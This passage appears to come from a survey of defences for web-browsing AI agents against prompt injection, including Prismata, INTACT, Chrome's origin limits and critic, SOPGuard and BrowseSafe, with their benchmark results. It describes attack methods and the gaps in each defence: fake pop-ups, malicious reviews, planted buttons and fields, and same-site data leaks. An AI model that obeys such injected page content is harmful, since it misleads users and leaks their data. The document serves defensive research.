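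Even with these errors, scoping by task removed far more risk than scoping by job. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the total risk, weighted by how dangerous each permission was. Adding the trained model raised this to 84.4%, although that figure also counts permissions the model wrongly withheld. Prismata's action gate judges one control at a time and can read the control's path, so its error rates may be quite different. It still involves the same trade-off, because opening the account settings so that the agent can check the delivery address makes the malicious reviewer's attack possible again, while keeping them closed may leave a customer who has moved house unable to complete the order.

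A task's needs can also change as the agent works. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* points out that an agent may discover new subgoals, which makes any fixed set of permissions too wide for some tasks or too narrow for others. For example, an agent asked to "order the steel kettle" may find that the shop first requires a phone number.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which least privilege can apply, including which tools an agent has, what values it passes to them and how much data it gets back. Prismata limits which controls the agent can use and how much data it gets back, but a capability attached to an element does not limit the values the agent enters, so an agent allowed to fill in the quantity field can order one kettle or sixty. The review also recommends measuring false denials and the burden on users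 along with attacks prevented, although the field has not yet agreed on criteria.

### Pop-up attacks on WebArena

Villa and Tan tested Prismata on copies of WebArena's sites, with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent's model. They adapted their attacks from *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024), in which agents clicked on fake pop-ups 86% of the time on average. Telling those agents to ignore pop-ups did not help.

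In Villa and Tan's versions, a pop-up imitates an advertisement and tries to send the agent to a malicious site. The "shortcut" pop-up offers to finish the task in one click, the "fake completion" pop-up reports that the task is already done, and the "ignore instruction" pop-up tries to override the user's request. An attack counts as successful if the agent interacts with the malicious content, whether or not any further harm follows. All figures in this table are percentages, averaged over three runs:

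| Test | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata | Tasks completed without Prismata | Tasks completed with Prismata | Pop-up removed or disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 29.9 | 26.6 | – |
| Shortcut | 63.9 | 2.1 | 11.2 | 24.4 | 88.4 |
| Fake completion | 92.5 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 24.8 | 95.8 |
| Ignore instruction | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 95.1 |
| Average of the three attacks | 85.5 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 23.0 | 93.1 |

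The last column measures the defence most directly. On average, Prismata failed to remove or disable the pop-up 6.9% of the time, yet only 0.7% of attacks succeeded. Villa and Tan explain that an agent sometimes ignores an attack without the defence's help. This is plausible for the shortcut pop-up, which the undefended agent often resisted, but less convincing for the "ignore instruction" pop-up, which worked on that agent every time. Perhaps Prismata sometimes removed enough of the pop-up to spoil the attack, but not enough to count as removing or disabling it. An agent more susceptible to these attacks might do worse than 0.7% with the same labels.

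Pop-ups are also a fairly easy test for Prismata, because they imitate a familiar kind of outside content and are meant to lead the agent away from the site. Prismata is mainly designed to stop attacks that use the site's own features to harm the user, such as by changing an email address.

The WASP tests do include that attack. Evtimov and colleagues combine 21 attacker goals with different user tasks, and Villa and Tan report results for two sets of 21. Only one of these 42 attacks worked on the undefended agent and none worked with Prismata, a difference far too small to show that Prismata helped.

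Chow and colleagues ran into the same limitation with other recent models. The 25.5% attack success rate of their browser-only agent counts cases where an injection influenced the agent's intermediate actions, but none of those attacks achieved its final goal. Nikolić and colleagues avoided the problem by strengthening WASP's attacks, whereas Villa and Tan used the plain versions.

Villa and Tan also tried adaptive versions of their three pop-ups on 20 WebArena tasks. The pop-ups succeeded on 100%, 65% and 85% of the tasks without Prismata, and on none with it. If the tasks are independent, zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. Pooling all 60 attempts lowers that limit to about 5%.

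Three kinds of pop-up cover only a small part of what an attacker could try. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, which tested six leading models, found that small changes to an interface or its context could double an attack's success rate. An attacker who understood Prismata would do better to look for a place on the path to a useful control that has no warning cue above it than to keep rewording a pop-up.

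When there was no attack, Prismata reduced task completion by 3.3 percentage points, about a ninth of the undefended agent's completion rate. That agent was weak compared with Chow and colleagues' browser-only agents, which completed 55.1% of a corrected selection of WebArena tasks. The tasks a weak agent can finish are probably the shorter ones, which give Prismata fewer opportunities to hide something important. A stronger agent might therefore lose more from the same restrictions, although it might also be better at finding another way to complete the task.

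### Comparison with an expert's labels

To check the labels themselves, Villa and Tan had an expert in web security and development label 20 pages, four from each of five WebArena sites, at about an hour per page. They then compared which elements remained available to the agent under the expert's labels and under those of six models, keeping the rest of Prismata the same.

Precision is the share of the elements a model left available that the expert would also have left available. Recall is the share of the elements the expert would have left available that the model also did. All six models had a precision above 93%. GPT-5.4-nano had the highest, at 98.7%, but its recall was only 82.7%, so it withheld about one in six of the elements that the expert would have allowed. Gemini 3 Flash had the best balance of precision and recall, with an F1 score of 95.1%.

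A model can have high precision and still miss a large share of the elements it should withhold, because trusted elements usually make up most of what remains on a page. If a model leaves 300 elements available at 98.7% precision, the expert would have withheld about four of them. If the expert would have withheld 20 elements on the whole page, the model has missed a fifth of them. The share of untrusted text left visible, which Seip and colleagues measured for SA-CUA, would be a better guide to safety.

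Villa and Tan acknowledge that an average can hide a single error on a critical element. Their 20 pages contained no attacks, so the comparison measures how well the models label benign pages but does not test whether an attacker can influence the labels on paths without a warning cue.

### The cost of reading so many paths

Prismata makes decisions about many elements on every page, which takes many model requests. Across 20 tasks, the agent's own requests took 1,650 seconds without Prismata. With it, they took 1,781 seconds, and the policy model, action gate and Biba parsing added 2,347 seconds. Total model time was therefore 2.5 times as long, although the user's wait may increase by less because Prismata sends many requests at once.

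The total cost of the 20 tasks rose from $1.11 to $1.62, or from about 5.5 to 8 cents per task. Without two kinds of caching, it would have been about $4.55. Critical paths on the same page begin with the same elements, so the model's provider can reuse its processing of the shared beginning, which saved $1.82. Prismata also stores complete answers and reuses them for identical requests, which saved $1.10.

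Stored answers are most useful when the agent returns to a site. In the survey, the share of paths that Prismata could have answered from its cache rose quickly on Mind2Web, where a task visits similar pages repeatedly, and more slowly on Common Crawl. An agent that visits thirty small shops once each would benefit less. Prismata can run on these shops without annotations, but each new page there is likely to need the most processing.

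### Images, dishonest sites and tasks that need reviews

Villa and Tan tested agents that mainly read the accessibility tree, and they acknowledge that Prismata does not cover attacks through images or sound. If an agent also receives a screenshot, an advertiser can put an instruction into a picture without changing the text that Prismata labels.

Prismata also assumes that the site's owner is honest. Even an honest owner has to follow good practice, because Prismata treats ordinary links within the site as harmless.

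The policy model may have to keep the reviews when the task depends on them. If the user wants the kettle only if buyers find it quiet, Prismata can make the reviews read-only, but the model that chooses the next click still reads them, which it would not do under UCM. The only remaining protection against a malicious review is then the limit on which controls the agent can use. That limit should still keep the agent out of the account settings. But a reviewer could get the agent to buy a noisy kettle by falsely describing it as silent, because "Buy now" has to work for the task to succeed. Chow and colleagues call this outcome manipulation.

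Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted content too, such as replying to customers' questions or following a link that a reviewer recommends. Villa and Tan expect such tasks to need full capabilities on every kind of content, which would leave Prismata nothing to restrict. They suggest handing the untrusted part to a separate, quarantined web agent in future work.

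## Recording who wrote each element and deciding on one at a time

UCM's labeller, SA-CUA and Prismata all infer who controls an element from the page's markup. If an advertising script adds a plain box to the kettle shop's main column, the markup may not show where the box came from. But the browser ran that script, so software that monitors the page as it loads can record the box's origin. INTACT, Iqbal's proposed defence, keeps such a record for every element. It also makes the agent's model decide on one element at a time, so that one element's text cannot steer what the agent does with another.

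### Tracing advertisements back to scripts

The recording technique comes from research on ad blocking. Most ad blockers use filter lists written by volunteers, and these lists are poor where there are few volunteers. *Filter List Generation for Underserved Regions* (Sjösten, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-maintained list for each of three countries. The one for Sri Lanka had 69 rules, and nobody had updated it for 22 months.

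*AdGraph* (Iqbal, Snyder and colleagues, 2018) modifies Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, to catch advertisements that the lists miss. The modified browser records each page load as a graph whose nodes represent elements, scripts and network requests. The edges show which script created or changed an element, and which script or element sent a request. Another node represents the parser, the part of the browser that turns the page's original markup into elements. Following the edges back from any element therefore leads either to a script or to the parser.

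A classifier then used 64 features of the graph to identify advertising and tracking requests. Its labels matched those of eight combined filter lists for 95.33% of requests. Iqbal and colleagues inspected 282 images that the classifier had flagged and the lists had not, and judged 132 of them to be advertising or tracking that the lists had missed.

AdGraph sometimes blamed the wrong script, for example when code ran after a timer. Sjösten and colleagues built a successor, PageGraph, which corrected many of these errors. They combined it with an image classifier to write new filter rules, which blocked 27.1% more advertising resources than existing lists in the three countries they studied. PageGraph is still in use. The test version of the Brave browser includes it, according to *pagegraph crawl*, Brave's guide to a page-crawling tool. *Where You Are Changes What You Get* (2026), which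 compares web security between countries, uses it to link each recorded action to a script.

Siby, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *WebGraph*, exposed a weakness in judging scripts by their web addresses. Trackers could fool AdGraph 8.7% of the time by randomising their own addresses, and 96.6% of the time if the site lent them one of its subdomains, such as `metrics.shop.example`. They cite an October 2020 count in which about 10% of the 10,000 most popular sites had at least one tracker disguised in this way. Their system, WebGraph, is the third of its kind and instead classifies scripts by what they do, such as storing an identifier and passing it on. This cut the trackers' success rate to about 8%.

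INTACT adopts the tracing but not the classifier, because it only has to determine whether a script belongs to the site, not whether it is an advertisement.

### Building the record

INTACT runs on an ordinary copy of Chromium and needs nothing from the site's developers. It builds its record in four steps:

1. Before the page loads, INTACT registers a small script that runs in every frame ahead of the page's own scripts. This script wraps the browser functions that create or change elements, such as `createElement` and `setAttribute`. When a page script calls one of them, the wrapper makes a note as well as passing the call on.
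2. The wrapper reads the call stack, the browser's list of the functions that are running at that moment. The first script address below the wrapper's own entry identifies the script responsible.
3. INTACT compares the domain of that script with the domain of the page. If they differ, it marks the element as third-party. If it cannot identify the script, it treats the element as untrusted. Elements from a document's original markup belong to whoever served the document.
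4. INTACT adds what an agent could do with the element, and what might happen as a result, under the rules of HTML.

Some code has no address, such as text that a script builds and then runs with the function `eval`. INTACT gives this code an artificial address that leads back to the script that created it. It also removes any address that the code declares for itself, so that one script cannot pass as another.

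Iqbal calls the result GENTREE. It combines the DOM of every frame, the accessibility tree and the authorship notes into one record per element. Suppose a script from an advertising network added the link for descaling tablets to the kettle page. Its record, adapted from one of Iqbal's examples, might look like this:

```
element        link 'Descaling tablets, 20% off'
document       shop.example              first party
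created by     ads.example/loader.js     third party
interactions   click, focus, hover
effects        navigate, send request
```

The browser would treat this link as the shop's own because it is in the shop's document.

The last two lines of the record come from 76 fixed rules about HTML elements. Another 14 rules adjust the result for the element's surroundings. For example, a word inside a link counts as clickable because the link is, and a disabled button loses all its interactions. If a script alone defines how an element behaves, INTACT lets the agent read it but not use it, unless its accessibility markup declares a role such as button.

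INTACT also sorts effects by whether the agent could undo them. Typing into one of the shop's own fields outside a form is a local change. Typing into a field in another company's frame is an external effect, because that company can read each value as soon as the agent enters it.

### Where the record can be wrong

Reading the call stack is a less reliable way to trace a change than modifying the browser. Iqbal and colleagues criticised the method in earlier work because some code can avoid appearing in the stack, and because a page script may access the original, unwrapped functions. When they replaced AdGraph's browser modifications with stack reading, the classifier's recall (the share of advertising and tracking requests it found) fell by 16%.

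INTACT deals with part of this problem by using artificial addresses and treating any element it cannot trace as untrusted. In Iqbal's crawl, it could not trace only 1.58% of the elements that scripts created or changed. It also identified the right author in all 24 test cases that Iqbal built to test this. But its wrappers run with the same privileges as the page's scripts, so Iqbal has to assume that no script tampers with them. Moving the wrappers into the browser, where AdGraph and PageGraph already work, would remove the need for this assumption but would require maintaining a modified browser.

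Comparing domains can mistake a site's own content for a third party's, and the reverse. INTACT treats `samsclubimages.com` as a third party to Sam's Club, although the retailer serves files from that domain. It would also treat a tracker on a borrowed Sam's Club subdomain as part of the retailer's site, and the same technique defeated AdGraph.

Shared code should cause similar errors, since INTACT attributes each element only to the nearest script on the stack. If the shop builds its pages with a code library hosted by another company, INTACT would attribute the shop's own elements to that company. If an advertising script calls a library hosted by the shop, INTACT would record the script's box as the shop's. The second error is the dangerous one, because the agent could then use the box without asking anyone.

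### How much the browser attributes to the wrong party

In September 2026, Iqbal recorded the landing pages of 1,270 websites from fifteen subject categories within the 50,000 most popular sites. The browser attributes an element to a third party only if the element is in a third party's frame or loads something from a third party. By that standard, third parties accounted for 10.0% of the elements on an average page, compared with 22.7% in INTACT's record. Across all pages combined, the browser missed 58.7% of third-party elements, and it missed at least one on 86% of pages.

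Many of the missed elements were ones an agent could use:

| What the third-party element can do | Elements found | Share the browser's attribution missed | Pages with at least one missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept typed text | 1,393 | 90.3% | 41.4% |
| Submit a form | 1,659 | 92.2% | 27.6% |
| Lead to another page | 176,996 | 75.6% | 65.0% |

The gap arises because a script that a site loads into its main document gets the same powers as the site's own code. *CookieGuard* (Nikkhah Bahrami, Fass and Shafiq, 2024) found at least one such outside script on 93.3% of 20,000 sites, and an average of 19 per site. It also found that outside scripts set 15 cookies on the average site and the site's own scripts set four, but the browser treats all of them as the site's. An agent that relies on origins, as Chrome's does when it hides frames unrelated to the task, would likewise accept whatever an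 outside script writes into the shop's document.

The 22.7% figure includes elements that the site created and an outside script later modified, so it is not the share of text that outsiders wrote. An element counts as modified even if the script only attached an event listener (code that runs when, for example, someone clicks). A script that counts clicks on a shop's "Buy now" button would therefore make the button a third-party element. Such modified elements made up 10.3% of the third-party elements on an average page, but they appeared on 65.8% of pages.

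### Planning one element at a time

A record of authorship does not stop a model from obeying what it reads. Iqbal assumes that an attacker can persuade the model of anything, and limits what a persuaded model can bring about. An ordinary agent reads the whole page at once, so a note anywhere on it can send the agent to any button. INTACT's model gets a separate call for each element. If the user wants two steel kettles, the call for the "Buy now" button might contain this:

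```
request      Order two of the steel kettle
so far       1. select on select, 2 elements back, same form
form         inside a form that started 3 elements back
element      <button>Buy now</button>
```

The second line records that the agent has just used a drop-down list, here the one for quantity. It gives the operation, the element type and the distance, but not the chosen value or any text from the page. The form line comes from the page's structure and also contains no page text. The model outputs whether the task needs this element and, if so, whether to click, type or select, and with what value. It never receives the authorship record or any element's number. INTACT's code attaches the answer to the element just shown to the model.

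Suppose a review tells the agent to open the account settings. The model sees the review only in the call about that review. If the model answers "click" in that call, the click applies only to the review's own paragraph. The code checks the click against the record and rejects it, because a paragraph outside any link or button cannot be clicked. The later call about the account-settings link does not include the review.

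Before every step, the code checks that the rules of HTML allow the operation on that element, and it requires the user to approve any step on a third-party element.

Calling the model for every element would take far too many calls, since the homepage of the film database IMDb has 3,355 elements. INTACT therefore first splits the page into pieces of about 1,500 characters and asks the model which ones are needed for the task. If several are, the model picks one. INTACT then goes through that piece element by element, continuing past its end only to finish a form.

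The calls that choose a piece read many elements together, so an attacker's text can influence the choice. A decision on the attacker's element also joins the list of earlier operations, where it can affect how the model reads the next element. Iqbal regards both as threats to whether the task gets done, not to what the agent is allowed to do. This may understate the risk on a page that lists several kettles. If a malicious review drew the agent to the wrong piece, the model would be given an "Add to basket" button that might not name its product, and might well press it. Because the button is the shop's own, nobody would be asked to approve the action.

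### An attack on an insurance comparison

Iqbal traces an attack on a page that compares quotes from four insurers. Each insurer's own script delivers its quote, and the user has asked for Insurer A's. Insurer B's script is not malicious, but it also displays promotional text that brokers submit. One broker, the attacker, adds a note asking AI assistants to open Insurer B's quote instead of Insurer A's.

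A planner that read the whole page opened Insurer B's quote. INTACT planned to open only Insurer A's, for these reasons:

| Element | What the model can decide | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer A's link | The request names this insurer, so the model chooses to click | Asks the user, because Insurer A's script created the link |
| The broker's note | The model may believe the note, but can act only on the note itself | Rejects any click, because the note is plain text |
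| Insurer B's link | The request does not call for it, and the note is not in this call | Nothing |

If the broker could also submit a link, the link's text could include an instruction to click it, and the model might follow that instruction. The code would then show the user, who wanted Insurer A, a request to approve opening a link from Insurer B's script.

In a second example, a payment company's frame on a checkout page contains a hidden field for the names of the items in the cart. The browser normally keeps the cart's contents from the payment company. The ordinary planner typed the names into the field along with the user's card details. INTACT did not enter the names, because the call about the hidden field contained nothing from the cart.

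However, every call includes the user's request. If the request contains a card number or home address, any outside party could plant a field for it, and the user's refusal would be the only remaining protection.

### What a persuaded model could still do

To test INTACT more widely, Iqbal planted one attack on each of 1,091 pages from the crawl. The model, GPT-6 Luna, was instructed to behave like a compromised agent and follow injected instructions even when they conflicted with the user's task. Iqbal compared INTACT with an ordinary planner that used the same model but read the whole page in one call.

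Half the attacks were notes that asked the agent to click something elsewhere on the page. The other half planted a text field that asked the agent to copy data from the page into it. Some of each were in the site's main document and some in a separate frame. The shares below combine attacks against the site's own elements or data with the smaller number against another third party's:

| Attack | Number | Got through the ordinary planner | Got through INTACT's planner |
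|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at another element | 545 | 74.1% | 1.5% |
| Aimed at the attacker's own element, in the main document | 273 | 79.1% | 43.6% |
| Aimed at the attacker's own element, in a separate frame | 273 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| All | 1,091 | 73.1% | 12.8% |

The percentages count different outcomes. A step in the ordinary planner's plan would go ahead, whereas INTACT's code would show the user a request for consent or reject the step. The ordinary planner's rate is probably an underestimate, because when Iqbal repeated 20 of the attacks that the planner had not followed, the planner followed 18 of them at least once in two more tries.

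The design explains the gap between the rows. An attack that asks for a step on another element has to influence a call that does not contain the attacker's text. In the eight cases where such an attack got through, the model chose to click the note itself, which the code would reject. When an attack asks for a step on the attacker's own element, the call that decides on that element does contain the attacker's text. In the main document, the attacker had also planted a "Continue" button, which looks like the next step of any form when seen on its own. The model chose to click it in all 119 cases that got through there.

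None of the 546 attacks that asked for page data obtained it from INTACT, while the ordinary planner copied the data in 345 of them. On the German recipe site lecker.de, however, INTACT's model guessed part of the data. The planted field contained an unfinished sentence from the page and a request for the words that followed. The model supplied the most likely next word, which happened to be correct.

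All these results depend on the user refusing the attacker's steps. INTACT would at least rarely ask for approval. On the same pages without attacks, only 112 of the 1,091 plans included a step on a third-party element. Of those, 58 answered a cookie or privacy dialog run by an outside company, 22 used the site's own second domain, and 32 used an embedded service such as a calendar or video player. About half the plans that interrupt the user would therefore do so over a cookie or privacy dialog, which most people dismiss without reading. They could easily approve a planted "Continue" button without reading it either.

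### Lost functionality and slow plans

Iqbal had a model judge whether the elements in each plan could provide what the task required, but did not carry out any of the plans. The model rated the ordinary planner's choice appropriate and INTACT's inappropriate on 40 of the 1,091 tasks (3.7%). Iqbal treats this share as the functionality lost to isolation.

This figure is probably too low. The judge gave no clear verdict on roughly a third of each planner's plans, mostly because it had no information about what later pages would offer. It reached a verdict on both plans for only 611 tasks, and 40 is 6.5% of those. It also rated 10.0% of INTACT's plans and 4.9% of the ordinary planner's inappropriate. The judge was the same model that had written the plans, and it was not shown what the agent would do with each element or what text it would enter.

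A direct comparison of the plans shows larger differences. INTACT's plans contained 69.7% of the ordinary planner's steps. About half of the missing steps were on elements outside the piece of the page that INTACT had chosen. On the travel site TravelChinaGuide, for example, it ticked the checkbox for one of the user's two cities but missed the other, which was in a different piece. A further 28.3% of the missing steps were responses to cookie or consent dialogs, mostly in tasks where the user had not asked for that.

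The method does not suit some tasks, because the model cannot compare values in different elements. For example, it cannot find the cheapest of six kettles when it sees only one price at a time. It also cannot follow an instruction to buy a kettle only if buyers find it quiet, because the call about "Buy now" contains no reviews. Leaving out the reviews prevents dishonest reviewers from influencing that decision, but it also excludes the honest reviews.

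Planning is also slow:

| Median per task | Ordinary planner | INTACT |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 1 | 55 |
| Time | 2.5 seconds | 83.2 seconds |
| Cost | $0.0021 | $0.0045 |

INTACT spends most of its time deciding on elements one at a time, because each decision takes the earlier ones into account. Iqbal notes that 88% of these decisions are "not needed" and leave the list of operations unchanged. INTACT could therefore decide on all the elements of a piece at once. If an element turned out to need an operation, INTACT would repeat only the decisions for the elements after it.

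Iqbal has not built this version, but estimates from replaying the recorded decisions that it would shorten the longest chain from 34 calls to five and the median time to 12.5 seconds. It would add about $0.0014 to the cost of a task. The estimate assumes that the model would repeat its earlier decisions and that parallel calls would be as fast as single ones.

### Reviews that the site serves itself

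The shop would normally store the malicious review on the kettle page in its database. The shop's server would include the review in the page's markup, or the shop's script would fetch and display it. INTACT records the review as the shop's in both cases. The record is correct about which code created the paragraph, but does not show who chose the words.

Iqbal accepts this because INTACT trusts whatever an honest site's own server and scripts deliver, a looser standard than Nikolić and colleagues use. The difference affects the most realistic attacks on logged-in users. INTACT's record would flag none of the attacks in WASP, because the site itself stores and serves the issues and comments that contain them.

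Deciding on one element at a time still limits what such a review can do. A plain-text review cannot affect the decision on the account-settings link, and the code rejects a click on the review itself. Neither protection uses the record of who wrote each element, so the test results for attacks on other elements should also apply here, although every attack in that test came from a third party.

A stored review containing a link is more dangerous. The link's text may persuade the model to click, the rules of HTML allow it, and the code does not ask the user because it treats the link as the shop's. The same happens in a variant of the insurance example, where the comparison site's own script fetches and displays the quotes. Iqbal suggests distrusting everything a script writes after it has received data from a third party, but has not implemented this. That would not help with reviews, which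 come from the shop's own server.

If INTACT asked the user about every step with an external effect, regardless of who wrote the element, it would ask at nearly every other step on pages without attacks. Such steps made up about 48% of all steps in the plans for those pages.

Methods that read the page's structure, such as Prismata, have nearly the opposite strengths. The two approaches would probably treat the kettle page as follows:

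| Content | Labeller that reads the page's structure | INTACT's record |
|---|---|---|
| Stored review in a box named `customer-reviews` | Marks it as untrusted | Counts it as the shop's |
| Plain paragraph added by an advertising script | May miss it | Marks it as third-party |
| Advertisement in the advertiser's own frame | Usually marks it as untrusted | Marks it as third-party |
| Stored review in a box with a meaningless name | May miss it | Counts it as the shop's |

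Iqbal proposes GENTREE as a foundation for other defences. A labeller could use it by distrusting any element that either method flags. Combining them this way would cover the first three rows, but it would also produce the false alarms of both methods. In the last row, both methods may fail, and an agent that reads the whole page would then treat the review as if the shop had written it.

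## Defences that do not divide the page: origin limits and injection detectors

Two other kinds of defence work without identifying who wrote each part of a page, so they can run on any site. Origin limits restrict which sites an agent can use and what it can transfer between them. Injection detectors check content before the agent reads it and flag anything that seems to contain an attack.

### Chrome's limits on where the agent can go

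*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that Google built both origin limits and injection detectors into Chrome's agent. The origin limits, called Agent Origin Sets, are designed to give each task one list of origins the agent may only read and another of origins where it may also click and type. When the agent's model proposes a new origin, a gating function decides whether the task needs it. The gating function never receives untrusted page content, so an injection cannot reach it directly.

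If the user asks the agent to read a kettle test on one site and then buy the winner from the shop, the lists might look like this:

```
kettletests.example   read only
shop.example          read and write
ads.example           not listed
mail.example          not listed
```

Chrome would then hide the advertiser's frame from the model. Even if an attacker fully controlled the agent, the agent could not open the user's mail. It could still copy what it had read on the test site into a form on the shop's site, because data may flow from any listed origin to any writable one.

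An agent can also leak data by requesting a web address that contains it. Ordinary code in Chrome therefore checks addresses the model has composed and allows only known public ones. If a page itself sends the browser to a new origin, a model checks the navigation first.

The first version of this system tracked only the list of writable origins, which presumably left the agent free to read the advertiser's frame. Google planned to tune the rest once it saw how often the limits interrupted real tasks. Google (2026) has since advised other developers of browser agents to restrict an agent to the origins relevant to its task.

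Origin sets don't block text that outside scripts write into the shop's document, or a malicious review that the shop serves itself. The agent needs write access to the shop's origin to buy the kettle, and that access also covers the account settings, which are on the same origin as the "Buy now" button.

### A second model that checks each action

Chrome's User Alignment Critic is meant to catch that case. After the agent chooses an action, this separate model judges whether the action serves the user's goal. If it vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the agent's model, which plans again. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, so text that the reviewer puts on the page does not reach it.

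How well this works depends on what the metadata contains. If it names the control, the critic can see that opening the account settings has nothing to do with ordering a kettle. If it gives only the type of action and the site, that click looks like any other click in the shop. But a control's name is also page content, so if the shop lets customers put links in their reviews, a critic that receives link names also receives some text that reviewers wrote. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planning model, but argues that approving or rejecting one action is a simpler job.

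A reviewer who wants the agent to buy a different kettle is more likely to succeed, because the task requires the agent to press "Buy now". Chrome's remaining protection is the user, whom the agent is supposed to ask before it completes a purchase, makes a payment or sends a message. The agent also asks before it opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never receives. Google pays up to $20,000 to people who demonstrate breaches of these boundaries, but Parker gives no error rates for the critic or the gating function.

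### Asking the user before data crosses origins

An agent remembers what it read on one site when it moves to the next, so it can carry data past the browser's same-origin policy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, show that this can leak data even without an attacker. For example, a page may contain a frame from another site. If the user asks the agent to write a summary of the page into one of the page's text boxes, the agent may include the frame's contents, which the page's owner can then read.

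Their defence, SOPGuard, works in three steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the data with the page's origin.
2. When the model writes something based on labelled data, such as a summary, the new text inherits the labels.
3. When the agent is about to write data into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin. If they differ, it stops and asks the user.

To test it, the team built SOPBench, which combines ten kinds of page that hold private data with five kinds that might receive it. Most of the pages are synthetic. In some tests the attacker owns the receiving page, and in others the attacker can only post on it. All five agentic browsers tested moved data between origins without permission. Adding SOPGuard to one of them, the open-source BrowserOS, reduced the violation rate to zero. The agent completed about as many tasks as before, and running time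 rose by between 2.07% and 5.79%.

SOPGuard applies the browser's definition of an origin strictly, so `www.shop.example` and `shop.example` count as different. A shop that runs its checkout on a separate subdomain could trigger an approval request for its own data. Legitimate tasks that span two sites can also trigger requests. Zverev and colleagues asked an agent to check a discount on a speaker against the regular price on a shopping search engine, which requires carrying the product's name from one site to the other. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs. Across all their tasks, however, it asked only 0.22 times per completed task, compared with 1.84 for SPIDES.

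### Attacks that stay on one site

SOPGuard asks so rarely partly because it ignores everything that happens within one origin. Suppose the malicious reviewer persuades the agent to change the customer's email address:

| Step | Label on the data | Where it goes | Does SOPGuard ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the review, which contains the attacker's address | shop.example | – | No |
| The agent opens the account settings | – | shop.example | No |
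| The agent types the attacker's address into the email field | shop.example | shop.example | No |
| The agent saves the change | – | shop.example | No |

The attacker never needed to move data between sites. The address came from the shop's page and goes back to it, so the labels match at every step.

Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard on MicroNet, under the same worst-case adversary they used to test SPIDES. Depending on the model, 53.2% to 73.2% of the attacks succeeded. The attack that copies a private recovery address into the user's public profile on the same social network succeeded in all 25 runs, and SOPGuard never requested approval.

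The results for injected instructions and for false data were as follows. All figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Instructions, no defence | Instructions, SOPGuard | False data, no defence | False data, SOPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.6 | 59.2 | 80.0 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.2 | 59.2 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.0 | 54.8 | 53.3 | 40.0 |
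| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.6 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 40.0 |

Some attacks across sites also succeeded. Attacks within one site make up 26 of the 56 attacks, or 46%, and even the lowest overall success rate is higher than that. SOPGuard checks the data an agent writes, but an injection on one site can also send the agent to another site to click a harmful button, and a click carries no labelled data to check.

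SOPGuard could score zero on SOPBench and still do so badly here because SOPBench counts only private data that crosses origins. MicroNet's worst-case adversary, by contrast, probably overstates SOPGuard's real failure rate, because real models resist some injected instructions.

### When the site itself is the attacker

The assumption that a site's owner is honest fails on a fraudulent shop's page. The attacker writes the menus, the class names and the scripts, so a labeller that looks for the operator's text and marks it as trusted will be marking the attacker's text. The origin is one of the few facts about the page that the attacker cannot forge, because the browser takes it from the address it connected to. SPIDES uses the origin to decide whose labels to accept.

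Origin limits can then contain the damage. A fraudulent kettle shop may control everything the agent does on the shop's pages, but Chrome's origin sets should keep the agent away from the user's mail, and SOPGuard should require confirmation before the agent copies anything from another site into the shop's forms. Neither protects what the user meant to give the shop. In the fake Walmart test, Comet filled in card details saved in the browser. Because those details didn't come from another website, a comparison of origins may not flag them.

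An origin also does not always correspond to one owner. One attacker in SOPBench sets up a Google Form and controls all its contents. Google serves forms and its users' private documents from the same host, so an agent that copied text from the user's document into the attacker's form would stay within one origin, and SOPGuard would not request permission.

### How a detector learns to recognise injections

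An injection detector is usually a small language model. Developers collect harmless pages, plant injections in some of them, and train the model to tell the two groups apart. When the agent loads a page, the detector checks it while the agent's model chooses an action, so the detector adds no delay if it finishes first.

An injection detector's detection rate is the share of attacked pages it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless pages it flags.

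Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, built a dataset of 14,719 pages for detecting prompt injection and reserved a quarter of them for testing. Drawing on the traffic of a commercial browser agent with millions of users, they took text from the kinds of site the agent often visits, removed personal details and wrapped the text in one of eight styles of HTML. They planted eleven types of attack and gave harmless pages the same sorts of hidden fields and comments that attackers use. Without these decoys, the detector memorised words that are common in attacks.

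BrowseSafe divides a long page into pieces and checks them in parallel. If any piece looks malicious, it flags the page, and the agent gets a placeholder instead, along with an explanation that leaves out the attacker's words. BrowseSafe detected 84.1% of the attacks in under a second. Its false-alarm rate works out at about 1.7%, slightly above the team's 1% target. A task may involve many pages, and if false alarms are independent, an agent that reads 20 harmless pages has a 29% chance of at least one.

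In *WebAgentGuard*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector entirely on synthetic pages. They had GPT-5 write websites on 164 topics in 230 visual styles and inserted instructions at random positions. The detector reads the page's text and a screenshot, and writes out its reasoning before it answers. If it raises an alarm, the user decides whether the agent continues or the task ends. The detector's two versions took 2.2 and 3.2 seconds, while the agents took 5.4 to 7.7 seconds to choose an action.

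### Results on unfamiliar sites and attacks

For an annotation-free defence, the most important results are those on sites and attacks that were missing from the training data. Zhang and colleagues retrained BrowseSafe several times, each time holding back one kind of variation:

| What the detector had not met in training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (ordinary split) | 0.905 |
| The websites | 0.935 |
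| The types of attack | 0.863 |
| The places where attackers put the text | 0.788 |

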